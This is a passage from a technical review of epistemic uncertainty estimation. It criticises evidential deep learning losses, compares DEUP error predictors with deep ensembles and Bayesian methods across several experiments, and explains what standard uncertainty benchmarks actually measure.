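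The first case of each theorem is too strong as stated. The squared error of the report's average prediction meets the condition, and this loss is proper because its expected value is lowest when the average is right. But it is not strictly proper, because it does not depend on the report's spread.

No loss on single labels can be strictly proper, because the label has the same probabilities under $Q$ as under the average of $Q$. The expected loss $S(R,Q)$ therefore depends on the belief $Q$ only through its average. Beliefs with parameters (1, 1) and (51, 51) both average 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss under both, and the two beliefs cannot each be their own unique best report, as strict properness requires. The same obstacle made the ambiguous X-rays look like the mixed ones, and a second label for each input removes it.

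Shen and colleagues add that the 2023 result applies only to losses computed from labels. In distillation, the ensemble members' predictions are samples of label probabilities, so a student network can learn their spread by ordinary methods.

### Comparing the output with retrained networks

If there is no true distribution $Q$, a test needs another standard. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) use a reference distribution, which is the distribution of predictions an ordinary network would make at an input if it were retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size. They approximate it in a simulation with one input variable and a yes-or-no label. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, where the true probability varies between 0.5 and 0.9. They train 100 ordinary networks, each on a new sample,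 and compare the spread of these networks' predictions with the output of evidential networks of the same architecture.

Without a penalty, the evidential networks produced almost no spread, and their evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty widened the spread but left it far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Trying six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 made little difference.

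Some methods compute the loss of the average prediction instead of the average loss. Parameters of (1, 1) and (51, 51) then have the same loss, so the labels don't determine the evidence. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the evidence varied widely with the random starting weights.

They describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". Minimizing the penalized loss is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over the training examples at a level set by $\lambda$, so training only determines how that total is distributed among the inputs. Their theorem for this case is fairly weak. It shows that for every data distribution, the output differs from the reference for some $\lambda$ and some input, which doesn't rule out a better match at another $\lambda$. The experiment supports the stronger claim, but only on a toy problem.

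The reference, like an ensemble's disagreement, leaves out any error that all the networks share. Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference is not necessarily the ground truth.

### Defences and repairs

Evidential networks often do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Jürgens and colleagues point out that this requires only a good ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10 improved as they lowered $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the evidence the network is trained to output on familiar images from 10 to 10,000. The number of images stayed the same, so the evidence can't be a count of them. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are detectors of unfamiliar inputs, trained to give a high total output on familiar data and, in some versions, a low total output on other data.

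*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, acknowledges that its loss doesn't lead to the right distribution. It follows Meinert and colleagues in treating evidential learning as a useful heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so the reported uncertainty depends on when training stops. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) is more critical and cites findings that the uncertainty can even increase with more data.

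Shen and colleagues address this by training several models on random subsets of the data and distilling their predictions into one network. In their experiments, the network's uncertainty behaved as epistemic uncertainty should, but the method loses the main advantage of evidential learning, that it needs only one model.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, keep the Dirichlet distribution but no longer ask a loss to determine the evidence. They train a classifier and a density estimator separately and set

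$$\alpha_k(x)=1+n\,\hat d(x)\,\hat p_k(x)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\hat d(x)$ the estimated density of inputs at $x$, and $\hat p_k(x)$ the classifier's probability for label $k$. The evidence is now high where data are dense and grows with the dataset. If both estimators converge to the truth, the distribution shrinks to the true label probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, this method separated familiar images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC stayed at 0.97 without the classifier but fell to 0.50 without the density estimate, so the ranking comes entirely from the density. Like other novelty scores, the density can't show that the classifier is consistently wrong in a well-sampled region. Its scale also remains partly arbitrary because it depends on the units of the input. For example, recording a parcel's weight in grams instead of kilograms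 divides both the density and the evidence by 1,000.

### Whether the objection reaches error predictors

An error predictor estimates the pointwise risk of a fixed main predictor, which has a definite value at each input. Held-out losses are noisy observations of that risk, so ordinary regression works and there is no $\lambda$ to choose. The theorems of Bengs and colleagues don't apply to this regression, and their 2022 paper mentions DEUP only as a separate approach.

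An error predictor can learn a learner's total expected error from single labels. Estimating the epistemic part requires subtracting the noise, which single labels don't determine, so the noise estimate has to come from repeated labels or some other source.

Uncertainty should also fall as data accumulate, a requirement that an error predictor trained for one fixed model can't meet. Bengs and colleagues trace the failure of evidential losses to a similar gap. A wide distribution is appropriate after four records but not after fifty thousand, yet the loss compares it with one label regardless of how much is already known.

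Lahlou and colleagues reply that DEUP addresses this concern by making the error predictor depend on the training dataset as well as the input. This is a good answer in principle, because the dataset and the random seed together determine the main predictor and hence its pointwise risk. The regression therefore again has a definite target, which changes as data arrive.

Suppose parcels on a route have a 0.7 probability of arriving on time, and the main predictor estimates this probability as the share of the route's $n$ past parcels that did so. Its squared loss on a new parcel, averaged over possible datasets, is $0.21(1+1/n)$. An error predictor that receives $n$ can learn that this average is 0.2625 for 4 records and 0.2121 for 100. Subtracting the noise of 0.21 leaves the excess risk, which correctly falls from 0.0525 to 0.0021 as the number of records grows.

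In practice, DEUP replaces the dataset with stationarizing features, which, like $n$ here, summarize it and lose information. If two of the four parcels were on time, the main predictor predicts 0.5 and its excess risk is 0.04. If three were, it predicts 0.75 and its excess risk is 0.0025. The error predictor returns 0.0525 in both cases because $n$ is the same. Density and the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel have the same limitation.

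Averaging over datasets that look alike is reasonable if the error predictor has learned from datasets like the current one. DEUP usually learns from a single dataset as it grows, so at every step it has to extrapolate from smaller versions of the same data. Lahlou and colleagues describe their training set for the error predictor as an approximation, and they support their choice of features with experiments, in which the input alone was not enough. If the relation between density and error differs in a newly explored region, the estimates there will be wrong at first. This mistake will be detectable from the next losses in that region, whereas it is impossible to tell from any number of single labels that a route with parameters (51, 51) should have had (1, 1).

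## Measured comparisons with ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An error predictor is useful only if the relation it has learned between features and losses still holds for new inputs, and this has to be tested by experiment. The main alternative is the deep ensemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg call the gold standard of uncertainty estimation. In 2023, Lahlou and colleagues published a comparison of DEUP with ensembles, dropout and other methods on images, drug combinations, function optimization and a control task.

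### House numbers shown to an object classifier

The image experiment used networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. No class fits a house number, so the right answer is "no" for every class. The Spearman correlation measures how well an uncertainty score ranks the house numbers by the network's loss on them, and the AUROC measures how well the score separates them from CIFAR-10 test images. Neither directly measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detector of unfamiliar images does not depend on the loss.

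Two of the competing methods, DUQ and DUE, need only one network. DUQ scores an image by how far its features are from those typical of each class. DUE applies an approximate Gaussian process to a network's features. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

| | Correlation with loss, ResNet-18 | Correlation with loss, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
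| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not reported | 0.929 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the losses best and tied with the ensemble on AUROC. Its lead in correlation with ResNet-18 was 0.045, and the reported variation over three random seeds was only 0.009 for DEUP and 0.004 for the ensemble, so differences between seeds probably don't explain the lead. DEUP also had the highest correlation on CIFAR-10 images with each of 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur. In 2026, Carlotti and colleagues' density-based method exceeded the AUROC of 0.933, reaching 0.97 on the same two datasets.

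The house numbers are an odd test of loss prediction because the right answer is always "no", so anyone who knew that an image was a house number could calculate the loss from the network's output. Ranking the house numbers by the network's highest class probability would probably give a better correlation than any method in the table, although the same score would mark the most familiar images as the most uncertain. On ordinary images the loss also depends on an unknown label, so success on house numbers is weak evidence that an error predictor will work there. One advantage of the test is that the labels contain no noise, so the whole loss is excess risk.

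### Where the advantage on images comes from

Lahlou and colleagues also trained the error predictor on different sets of inputs. The bit in this table records whether an image was in the training data.

| Inputs to the error predictor | Correlation, ResNet-18 | Correlation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.352 | 0.376 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Variance and bit | 0.401 | 0.419 |
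| Density and bit | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density, variance and bit | 0.426 | 0.465 |

With the image alone, the error predictor's correlation is 0.352 (0.366 in the appendix text), below the ensemble's 0.381 for ResNet-18. Adding the image to density and variance reduces the correlation from 0.419 to 0.382, which removes nearly all of DEUP's lead. The main results list only density and variance as the features behind 0.426, but the appendix lists all three features. The difference is too small to change the order of the methods.

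The variance comes from DUE, one of the competing methods, which has a correlation of 0.378 without an error predictor. DEUP improves on DUE's score here by learning from errors, but it can't replace DUE because it depends on DUE's variance. Lahlou and colleagues compared the feature sets on the same house-number images they used for the main result, so the best set's score is probably somewhat too high.

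Used alone as a score, the log density has a correlation of 0.305 with the loss, but an error predictor that receives only the density and the bit reaches 0.403. The bit is the same for every house number, so the predicted loss can vary only with the density. If the predicted loss always rose as the density fell, it would rank the images in the same order as the density does, and the correlation would be the same. The error predictor must therefore have learned a relation that rises over some ranges of density and falls over others. A fixed rule that rarer images are more uncertain would miss such a relation, but a relation this irregular may be peculiar to these two datasets.

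### Drug combinations

The drug experiment is closer to an ordinary prediction problem. The task is to predict how strongly a pair of cancer drugs affects one cancer cell line. The dataset has 1,385 pairs, split 40% for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. Each drug is described by its chemical structure and its effects on gene activity in two cell lines. The table gives averages over three seeds.

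| | Correlation with error | Share of the highest possible correlation | Coverage of a nominal 68% interval | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.14 | 0.25 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
| DUE | 0.12 | 0.80 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 0.75 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

The second column adjusts for the fact that even a perfect uncertainty estimate can't predict the size of each individual error, because an outcome can land close to the prediction by chance. Lahlou and colleagues calculated the correlation that each method would have if its uncertainty estimates were exactly right. For DEUP this maximum is 0.63, so its actual correlation of 0.47 is three quarters of the maximum. DUE's maximum is only 0.15 because its estimates are nearly the same for every pair. DUE's share of its maximum is 0.80, but with a margin of 0.79, that figure is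 too imprecise to be very informative.

An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain 68% of the outcomes, but DEUP's intervals contain about half that share. If the errors follow a normal distribution, DEUP's intervals would need to be about twice as wide to reach 68%, and the ensemble's about seven times as wide. DEUP's estimates are much closer to the right size than the ensemble's, but a user who took them literally would still be overconfident.

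The comparison also puts the ensemble at an unnecessary disadvantage. Its three networks learned only to predict the outcome, by minimizing squared error, so its intervals reflect disagreement among the networks but not noise. In the original deep ensemble method, each network also predicts a noise variance, which widens the intervals. DEUP's error predictor learns the total out-of-sample error, including noise, and Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract the noise in this experiment. They tested both methods on total error, which only DEUP was estimating. An ensemble that also estimated noise would have made the comparison fairer, and it's hard to say how much of DEUP's lead would have remained.

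The comparison also disadvantages DEUP, because its main predictor learns from only half of the training pairs, about 277, while the competing methods' networks learn from all 554.

### Searching for a maximum

In the optimization experiments, an algorithm searches for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. It picks the point with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new value would exceed the best one so far, counting a lower value as zero improvement. To calculate this, it uses the predicted value and the uncertainty estimate as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

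The scale of the uncertainty can determine where such a search samples next. Suppose the best value so far is 0.9. A point right beside it has a predicted value of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected improvement is 0.004. An unexplored point has a predicted value of 0.5. If its standard deviation is 0.1, its expected improvement is less than a millionth, and the search samples the nearby point. If its standard deviation is 0.4, its expected improvement is 0.033, and the search samples the unexplored point instead.

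Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a one-dimensional function with several peaks, starting from six known points and repeating the search five times. The search found the highest peak with DEUP, but with a Gaussian process it tended to get stuck on lower peaks and needed more than 50 further steps on average, which was worse than picking points at random. Searches using dropout or an ensemble of three networks also got stuck. This comparison is limited because Lahlou and colleagues designed the function to have many peaks, and a method that does worse than random selection is a weak baseline. On a standard two-dimensional test function, DEUP was again the only method that consistently found the maximum within 56 evaluations.

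The ten-dimensional experiment is more informative because the main predictor is a Gaussian process and the error predictor takes only its variance as input. The search got stuck when it used the variance directly, but it found the maximum in all three runs when it used the error predicted from that variance. The same correction improved TuRBO, a stronger search method that fits several local Gaussian processes, with a budget of 120 evaluations, and the benefit was larger in higher dimensions.

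In these higher-dimensional tests, the second model recalibrates the Gaussian process's uncertainty by comparing it with observed errors. This is useful, but a smaller achievement than finding errors that the variance does not indicate.

### Balancing a pole

Over five runs of the CartPole task, the agent with DEUP's exploration bonus reduced its average regret faster than three other agents. Average regret is the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible one. Of the other agents, one sometimes acted at random, another used dropout, and the third used an ensemble-like method called Bootstrapped DQN.

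The only input to DEUP's error predictor was the log density of the current state, so its bonus depended on how common that state had been so far. None of the competing methods received a bonus for visiting rare states. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from learning the size of the errors or just from using density. Lahlou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave harder environments to future work.

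### Computational cost

Lahlou and colleagues state that training DEUP with density and variance features takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks. This estimate looks too low for the image experiment. Training the main predictor on five folds, each of which leaves out a fifth of the classes, and then on all the classes is equivalent to $5\times0.8+1=5$ full training runs. The variance networks are about the same size, so they bring the total closer to ten. One complete run took one and a half to two days on a single graphics processor.

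Much of this computation goes into producing out-of-sample errors without a held-out set. A company that already has a trained model and spare labelled examples needs to train only the error predictor and any models that supply its features.

| | Networks to train | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout, as in the image experiment | 1 | 50 |
| DEUP, as in the image experiment | 6 main predictors, 6 density estimators, 6 variance networks, 1 error predictor | 1 of each kind |
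| Error predictor on the input alone, with held-out labels | 1 main predictor, 1 error predictor | 2 |
| Loss output on the main network | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes the version that takes the least compute, which adds a second output to the main network. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports timings on CIFAR-10 in which each pass through the training data took about 7% longer on average with a loss output than without one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

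DEUP needs fewer forward passes per prediction than an ensemble of five, which matters for a model that makes millions of predictions. But averaging the networks' outputs in an ensemble also makes the prediction more accurate, while an error predictor leaves it unchanged.

### Failed outlines in medical scans

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent test from medical imaging, where networks outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. It compares ways of finding the scans that a network has outlined badly. It measures the quality of an outline by its Dice score, which is twice its overlap with the true outline divided by the sum of their sizes. If each outline contains 100 points and they share 80, the score is 0.8. The loss is one minus this score.

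Zenk and colleagues' error predictor is a network that takes the scan and the predicted outline and estimates the Dice score. They trained it on cross-validation errors, so its targets were out-of-sample, as in DEUP. The main alternative was an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts its own outline. The average Dice score across the ten pairs of outlines measures how well the networks agree. They also applied this agreement measure to repeated dropout passes.

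The datasets differ in size and in how far the test scans depart from the training scans.

| | Training scans | What is new in the test scans | Error predictor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 235 | More low-grade tumours | Good |
| Heart | 190 | Scanners from other manufacturers | Good |
| Kidney tumour | 367 | Nothing | Good |
| Covid | 160 | Other institutions | Far behind the best |
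| Prostate | 26 | Other institutions | Far behind the best |

Agreement within the ensemble was the best score overall, and agreement between dropout passes was a close second. The error predictor often came third, but it fell well behind on the Covid and prostate scans. Zenk and colleagues suggest that the small number of training scans and the strong shift may be responsible. They also note that, unlike earlier work on such predictors, they did not balance the training examples between good and bad outlines, so a more careful version might have performed better.

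Zenk and colleagues' main measure somewhat favours ensembles because it depends on the size of the losses as well as the ranking. They accept scans one at a time, most confident first, calculate the average loss of the accepted scans at each step, and then average those values. A lower score is better. For three scans with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the best order gives averages of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, and a score of 0.18. The reverse order gives 0.43. An ensemble that halved all three losses would halve the score even if it ranked the scans no better. Ensembles did draw better outlines on average, but Zenk and colleagues found broadly consistent results with other measures, including rank correlation, which isn't affected by the overall level of the losses.

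The ensemble's members also made some of the same errors, which their agreement could not reveal. In one kidney scan, all of them outlined masses outside the kidneys and one kidney too many. On the Covid scans, agreement differed substantially from the actual Dice score but still ranked the scans well. Shared errors are the main theoretical argument for error predictors, but they were not common enough here for the error predictor to outperform the ensemble's agreement score.

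### Nineteen methods on photographs

Mucsányi and colleagues tested nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, with five seeds for each. The methods include ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation, Gaussian-process methods and two error predictors, one for the log loss and one for the probability that the classification is correct. Both error predictors are extra outputs of the main network and are trained on the same examples, so their targets are in-sample errors and the results don't directly test DEUP.

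On ImageNet, most methods distinguished correct from incorrect classifications about as well as an ordinary network's own output, with AUROCs within 0.014 of that baseline. Two evidential methods did better, but their classifications were less accurate. A method built to detect unfamiliar images did worse. Neither the error predictors nor the ensemble differed much from the baseline. This fits the theory that a second model adds little when the main predictor's probabilities are already good, although the use of training errors may also have limited the error predictors' performance.

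The evaluation method again favoured the ensembles. For ensembles and Bayesian methods, Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning a set of predictions into one uncertainty score and reported the best. An error predictor produces a single number, so there was only one score to test.

Several people had labelled each test image, so Mucsányi and colleagues could compare each method's scores with the noise in the labels. On ImageNet, the loss predictor's scores followed this noise less closely than the baseline's did. On CIFAR-10, the loss predictor was among the methods that followed it most closely, and the correctness predictor was the best on average. Mucsányi and colleagues find the CIFAR-10 result reasonable because noise largely determines which familiar images a network gets wrong. For the same reason, a predicted loss on familiar CIFAR-10 images is largely an estimate of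 noise.

The methods ranked quite differently on the two datasets. For nine of thirteen measures, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.5 or less. DEUP's image results all come from networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they are a poor guide to how DEUP would compare with ensembles on larger problems.

### Labels, similarity, features and noise

How many held-out labels an error predictor needs depends on how much it has to learn from them. In the ten-dimensional optimization task, 20 starting points provided 80 recorded errors, enough to learn a useful relation between one feature and the error. In the prostate experiment, a network had to learn from 26 scans what a bad outline looks like in three dimensions. With only a few dozen labels, it seems safer to use them to correct an existing score. The simplest way is temperature scaling, which fits a single number on held-out data. On ImageNet,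 it made the predicted probabilities much better calibrated but ranked right and wrong answers no better than the baseline did.

A predictor that uses few features can still fail. Zenk and colleagues also trained a regression forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the Dice score from five simple quantities, such as the average confidence inside the outline and the number of separate pieces. The forest did better than average confidence alone on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans. Labels were scarce for the prostate scans, and 86 of the 92 in the test set came from other institutions, so they were also less similar to the training scans.

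An error predictor has to be trained on errors similar to those it will predict. Zenk and colleagues' cross-validation split the training scans by patient, and those scans did not represent the institutions that appeared only in the test set. Lahlou and colleagues instead left out whole classes of images, so the error predictor was trained on unfamiliar objects before it was tested on house numbers. A hospital group could do something similar by leaving out one hospital at a time, if its training data come from several. An ensemble doesn't need this preparation. Some prostate scans in the test set showed a coil that was absent from the training scans, and the members' outlines became unstable there, which served as a warning without requiring labels.

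The effect of a shift also depends on the main predictor's training data. When Mucsányi and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs so heavily that accuracy fell below 25%, nearly all methods still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the methods became worse at this as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that ImageNet covers such a wide range of photographs that distorted ones differ less from what the network was trained on.

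The error predictors with the strongest results take an ensemble's or a Gaussian process's uncertainty as an input feature. If an ensemble is already available and some labels can be spared to train an error predictor, there is little reason not to use both. Comparing the error predictor's estimates with the ensemble's raw disagreement on fresh examples will show whether the predictor helped.

Noise matters least where the outcomes come from a deterministic calculation. Models of the forces between atoms, for example, learn from quantum-mechanical calculations that contain very little noise when carried out precisely. These conditions suit both error predictors and Bayesian methods designed for misspecification. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) applies one such method, POPS, which produces an ensemble of models whose spread is meant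 to cover the errors that remain when data are abundant. In the paper's experiments, the ensemble estimated the errors well and bounded the worst of them, with negligible extra computation for models that are linear in their features. Tests of an error predictor for such a model should therefore include comparisons with both POPS and an ordinary ensemble.

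## What the standard tests of epistemic uncertainty measure

Calculating the excess risk requires the true distribution of outcomes at each input, but ordinary datasets contain only one outcome per input. Researchers therefore usually grade estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how useful they are for a task, such as recognizing unfamiliar inputs or choosing examples to label. Paplhám and colleagues set out which score would solve each task perfectly.

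| Task | Best possible score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection: recognize inputs from another source | How much more common the input is in the other source than in the training data |
| Active learning: choose examples to label | How much its label would lower the retrained model's average loss |
| Selective prediction: decline inputs to keep the average loss low | Pointwise risk |
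| Regret task: decline inputs to keep the average excess risk low | Excess risk |

The regret task is the only test in which the excess risk itself would get the best score. A method can rank first in any of the other tests and still estimate excess risk poorly.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The best score for out-of-distribution detection is the ratio of two densities, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. If a kind of parcel makes up 10% of the unfamiliar set and 1% of the training data, its ratio is 10. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score detects more of the unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms, so none has a higher AUROC.

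This ratio doesn't include the outcomes or the main predictor. A million more training parcels from the same routes would reduce the excess risk but leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers happened to choose.

In one experiment, the main predictors estimated how old a person looks from a photograph of their face, and the unfamiliar images were drawings, dolls and animals. The uncertainty scores of fourteen methods separated these images from the ordinary faces with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.68. Paplhám and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the same image features to tell the two sets apart, and it reached 0.98. The sets came from different sources, and part of the classifier's success came from differences in style between them, because it also separated ordinary faces in one source from those in the other with an AUROC of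 0.94. Still, the features contained the information needed for this test, and the uncertainty scores reflected little of it.

### Choosing examples to label

In active learning, the best score for a single label is the expected reduction in the average loss. Noise doesn't depend on the training set, so it cancels, and only the change in excess risk remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[ER(f,x')-ER(f_{+(x,y)},x')\big]$$

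Here $f_{+(x,y)}$ is the main predictor after retraining with the new example, and $x'$ is a random input from those the model will be used on. The formula includes the excess risk at every input, while an uncertainty estimate concerns only the excess risk at $x$.

Suppose the main predictor estimates each route's delivery time as the average of its past times, and the noise variance is 4, so that the expected excess risk with $n$ records is $4/n$. One route has a single record and carries 0.1% of the parcels. Another has four records and carries 30%. A new record lowers the excess risk from 4 to 2 on the first route and from 1 to 0.8 on the second. Weighted by each route's share of the parcels, these reductions are 0.002 and 0.06. The company should therefore buy a record for the second route, although its excess risk is only a quarter of the first's.

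Computing this score for a neural network would require retraining the network for every candidate and every possible label, so researchers approximate the score. A Bayesian learner can instead aim to learn as much as possible about its parameters. The best score for one label is then the mutual information, which equals the expected excess risk under log loss. This special case doesn't extend to batches, because two nearly identical inputs can both have high mutual information even though the second label would add little to the first.

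### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer for two purposes. Selective prediction does so to keep the average loss low on the inputs it answers. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) instead proposes declining an input when the system's loss is expected to exceed the Bayes predictor's by more than a set threshold.

To grade a score for this second purpose, one can sort the test inputs by the score and accept them one at a time, least uncertain first. The regret-coverage curve plots the average excess risk of the accepted inputs against the share accepted, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area to 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one, so that a method doesn't get a good result just because its predictions are accurate.

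Consider three equally common routes:

| | Noise | Excess risk | Pointwise risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Route B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Route C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Sorting by excess risk accepts A, then C, then B. The average excess risk of the accepted routes is 0, then 0.5, then 1.67, which gives an area of 0.72. In a random order, the expected average is 1.67 at every step. Sorting by pointwise risk accepts C, then B, then A, and the averages are 1, 2.5 and 1.67. The area is 1.72, or 1.06 after rescaling, so even a perfect estimate of the pointwise risk does slightly worse here than a random order. A perfect estimate of the excess risk does even worse in selective prediction, where its rescaled area is 1.77.

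A company may want to answer as many inputs as possible while limiting both averages. As mentioned earlier, the best score is then a weighted sum of the noise and the excess risk,

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x)+\lambda\,ER(f,x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1$$

as long as ties have probability zero. The reason is easiest to see with limits on the total loss and the total excess risk of the accepted inputs, and the proof for averages reduces to a similar problem. Each accepted input uses up some of both limits. If $a$ is the price of a unit of loss and $b$ the price of a unit of excess risk, accepting $x$ costs

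$$a\,\big(A(x)+ER(f,x)\big)+b\,ER(f,x)=a\,A(x)+(a+b)\,ER(f,x)$$

Excess risk counts against both limits and noise against only one, so excess risk gets at least as much weight as noise. If only the average loss is limited, $b=0$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which gives the same order as the pointwise risk. If only the excess risk is limited, $\lambda=1$. If the two limits are weighted equally, $\lambda=\tfrac23$ and the three routes score 2.67, 3 and 1.33. The company should then accept C, A and B in that order, which differs from both earlier orders.

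The best score also differs between tasks on a simulated problem where everything is known and the model is correctly specified. The problem has a single input, with one region where the true function oscillates quickly, another with few training points and a third with strong noise. For each task, Paplhám and colleagues selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores. The selections for selective prediction and the regret task had 26% of their combined inputs in common. Selective prediction shared at most 1% with detection or either version of active learning, and no other pair of tasks shared more than 35%.

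### Human labels as a reference

Testing an estimate of excess risk on real images requires a substitute for the true label distribution. The usual choice is CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* and found that fine-tuning networks on these labels gave the lowest log loss on other photographs. This suggests that disagreements among the labelers contain real information about the images.

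Fifty labels per image are still only a sample. Suppose people are evenly split on an image and a network predicts exactly 50:50. The true excess risk is zero, but the observed labels rarely split 25 to 25, so the measured excess risk averages 0.01 under the Brier loss (the squared loss summed over the label probabilities). This error is small, but it is larger for noisier images, so the reference for excess risk also reflects a little of the label noise.

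*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) also adds a second test, because the labels might be a noisy measure of ambiguity. This test crops each image at random to between a quarter and all of its original width and height. Smaller crops contain less information, so the researchers controlled the source of the extra uncertainty.

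### Fourteen methods in four tests

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the photographs of faces, and DCIC, a group of eight smaller image collections with subjects such as plankton and trees. The methods include ensembles, dropout, Bayesian approximations, evidential networks and density-based scores. None of them is an error predictor, so the benchmark does not test direct prediction.

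These are the ranks of five methods on CIFAR-10H. The last two tests use log loss. "Near" detection uses photographs from CIFAR-100, and "far" detection uses less similar images, such as digits and textures. SWAG approximates a posterior from snapshots of one network's training. DDU scores an image by the density of its features, and the variational network learns a mean and a variance for every weight.

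| | Detection, near | Detection, far | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variational network | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The deep ensemble came first in near detection and active learning but eighth in the regret task. On DCIC, with networks trained on the full set of human labels, DDU had the highest average AUROC but came fourteenth of fifteen in the regret task.

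The next table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the methods and the regret task's ranking. The DCIC values are medians that exclude three collections where the regret ranking changed too much between random seeds.

| | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, near | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Detection, far | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
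| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret task with another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The figures for detection on CIFAR-10H therefore make detection an unsafe substitute for the regret task, but they don't show that the two rankings are unrelated.

The regret ranking depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under log loss and Brier loss correlate at 0.42, and the evidential network ranks first under log loss but thirteenth under Brier loss. Its first place reflects how well it ordered its own errors, not how good its predictions were. Its errors were large, and before rescaling it had the largest area of all, 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble.

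### Why selective prediction agrees with the regret task

The best scores for the two tasks are different, but the correlation is still 0.96 because, on CIFAR-10H, the images with high pointwise risk are nearly always those with high excess risk. The rank correlation between the two quantities is 0.99 for the typical method, and excess risk makes up 69% of the loss.

Training on one label per image can produce this pattern by making a network nearly certain even about images on which people disagree. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. If everyone calls the image a cat, the noise is zero and the excess risk is 0.01 nats. If 30% of people call it a dog, both are higher, with noise of 0.61 nats and excess risk of 0.78 nats.

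Paplhám and colleagues weakened this link on DCIC, where the training images also have repeated labels, by training the networks on the full distribution of human labels instead of the most common label. The median share of excess risk in the loss fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between excess risk and pointwise risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection of tree images, the agreement between the rankings by selective prediction and by the regret task fell from 0.98 to 0.25, although the regret ranking stayed stable between seeds. Selective prediction can therefore replace the regret task on some datasets, but identifying them requires repeated labels.

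### Buying labels with the true excess risk

Repeated labels also let researchers test directly whether excess risk is a good guide to which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues used the human labels to measure the true excess risk of the learner's current model on each image, then gave the learner labels for the images with the highest values.

On DCIC with one label per image, selecting images by their true excess risk gave a lower average accuracy than random selection in every seed on six of seven collections, by 1% to 7%. With the full label distributions, accuracy was always within 3% of random selection. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than the true excess risk in 79 of 81 comparisons. On the faces, the true excess risk beat random selection for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them the method's own uncertainty estimates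 did even better.

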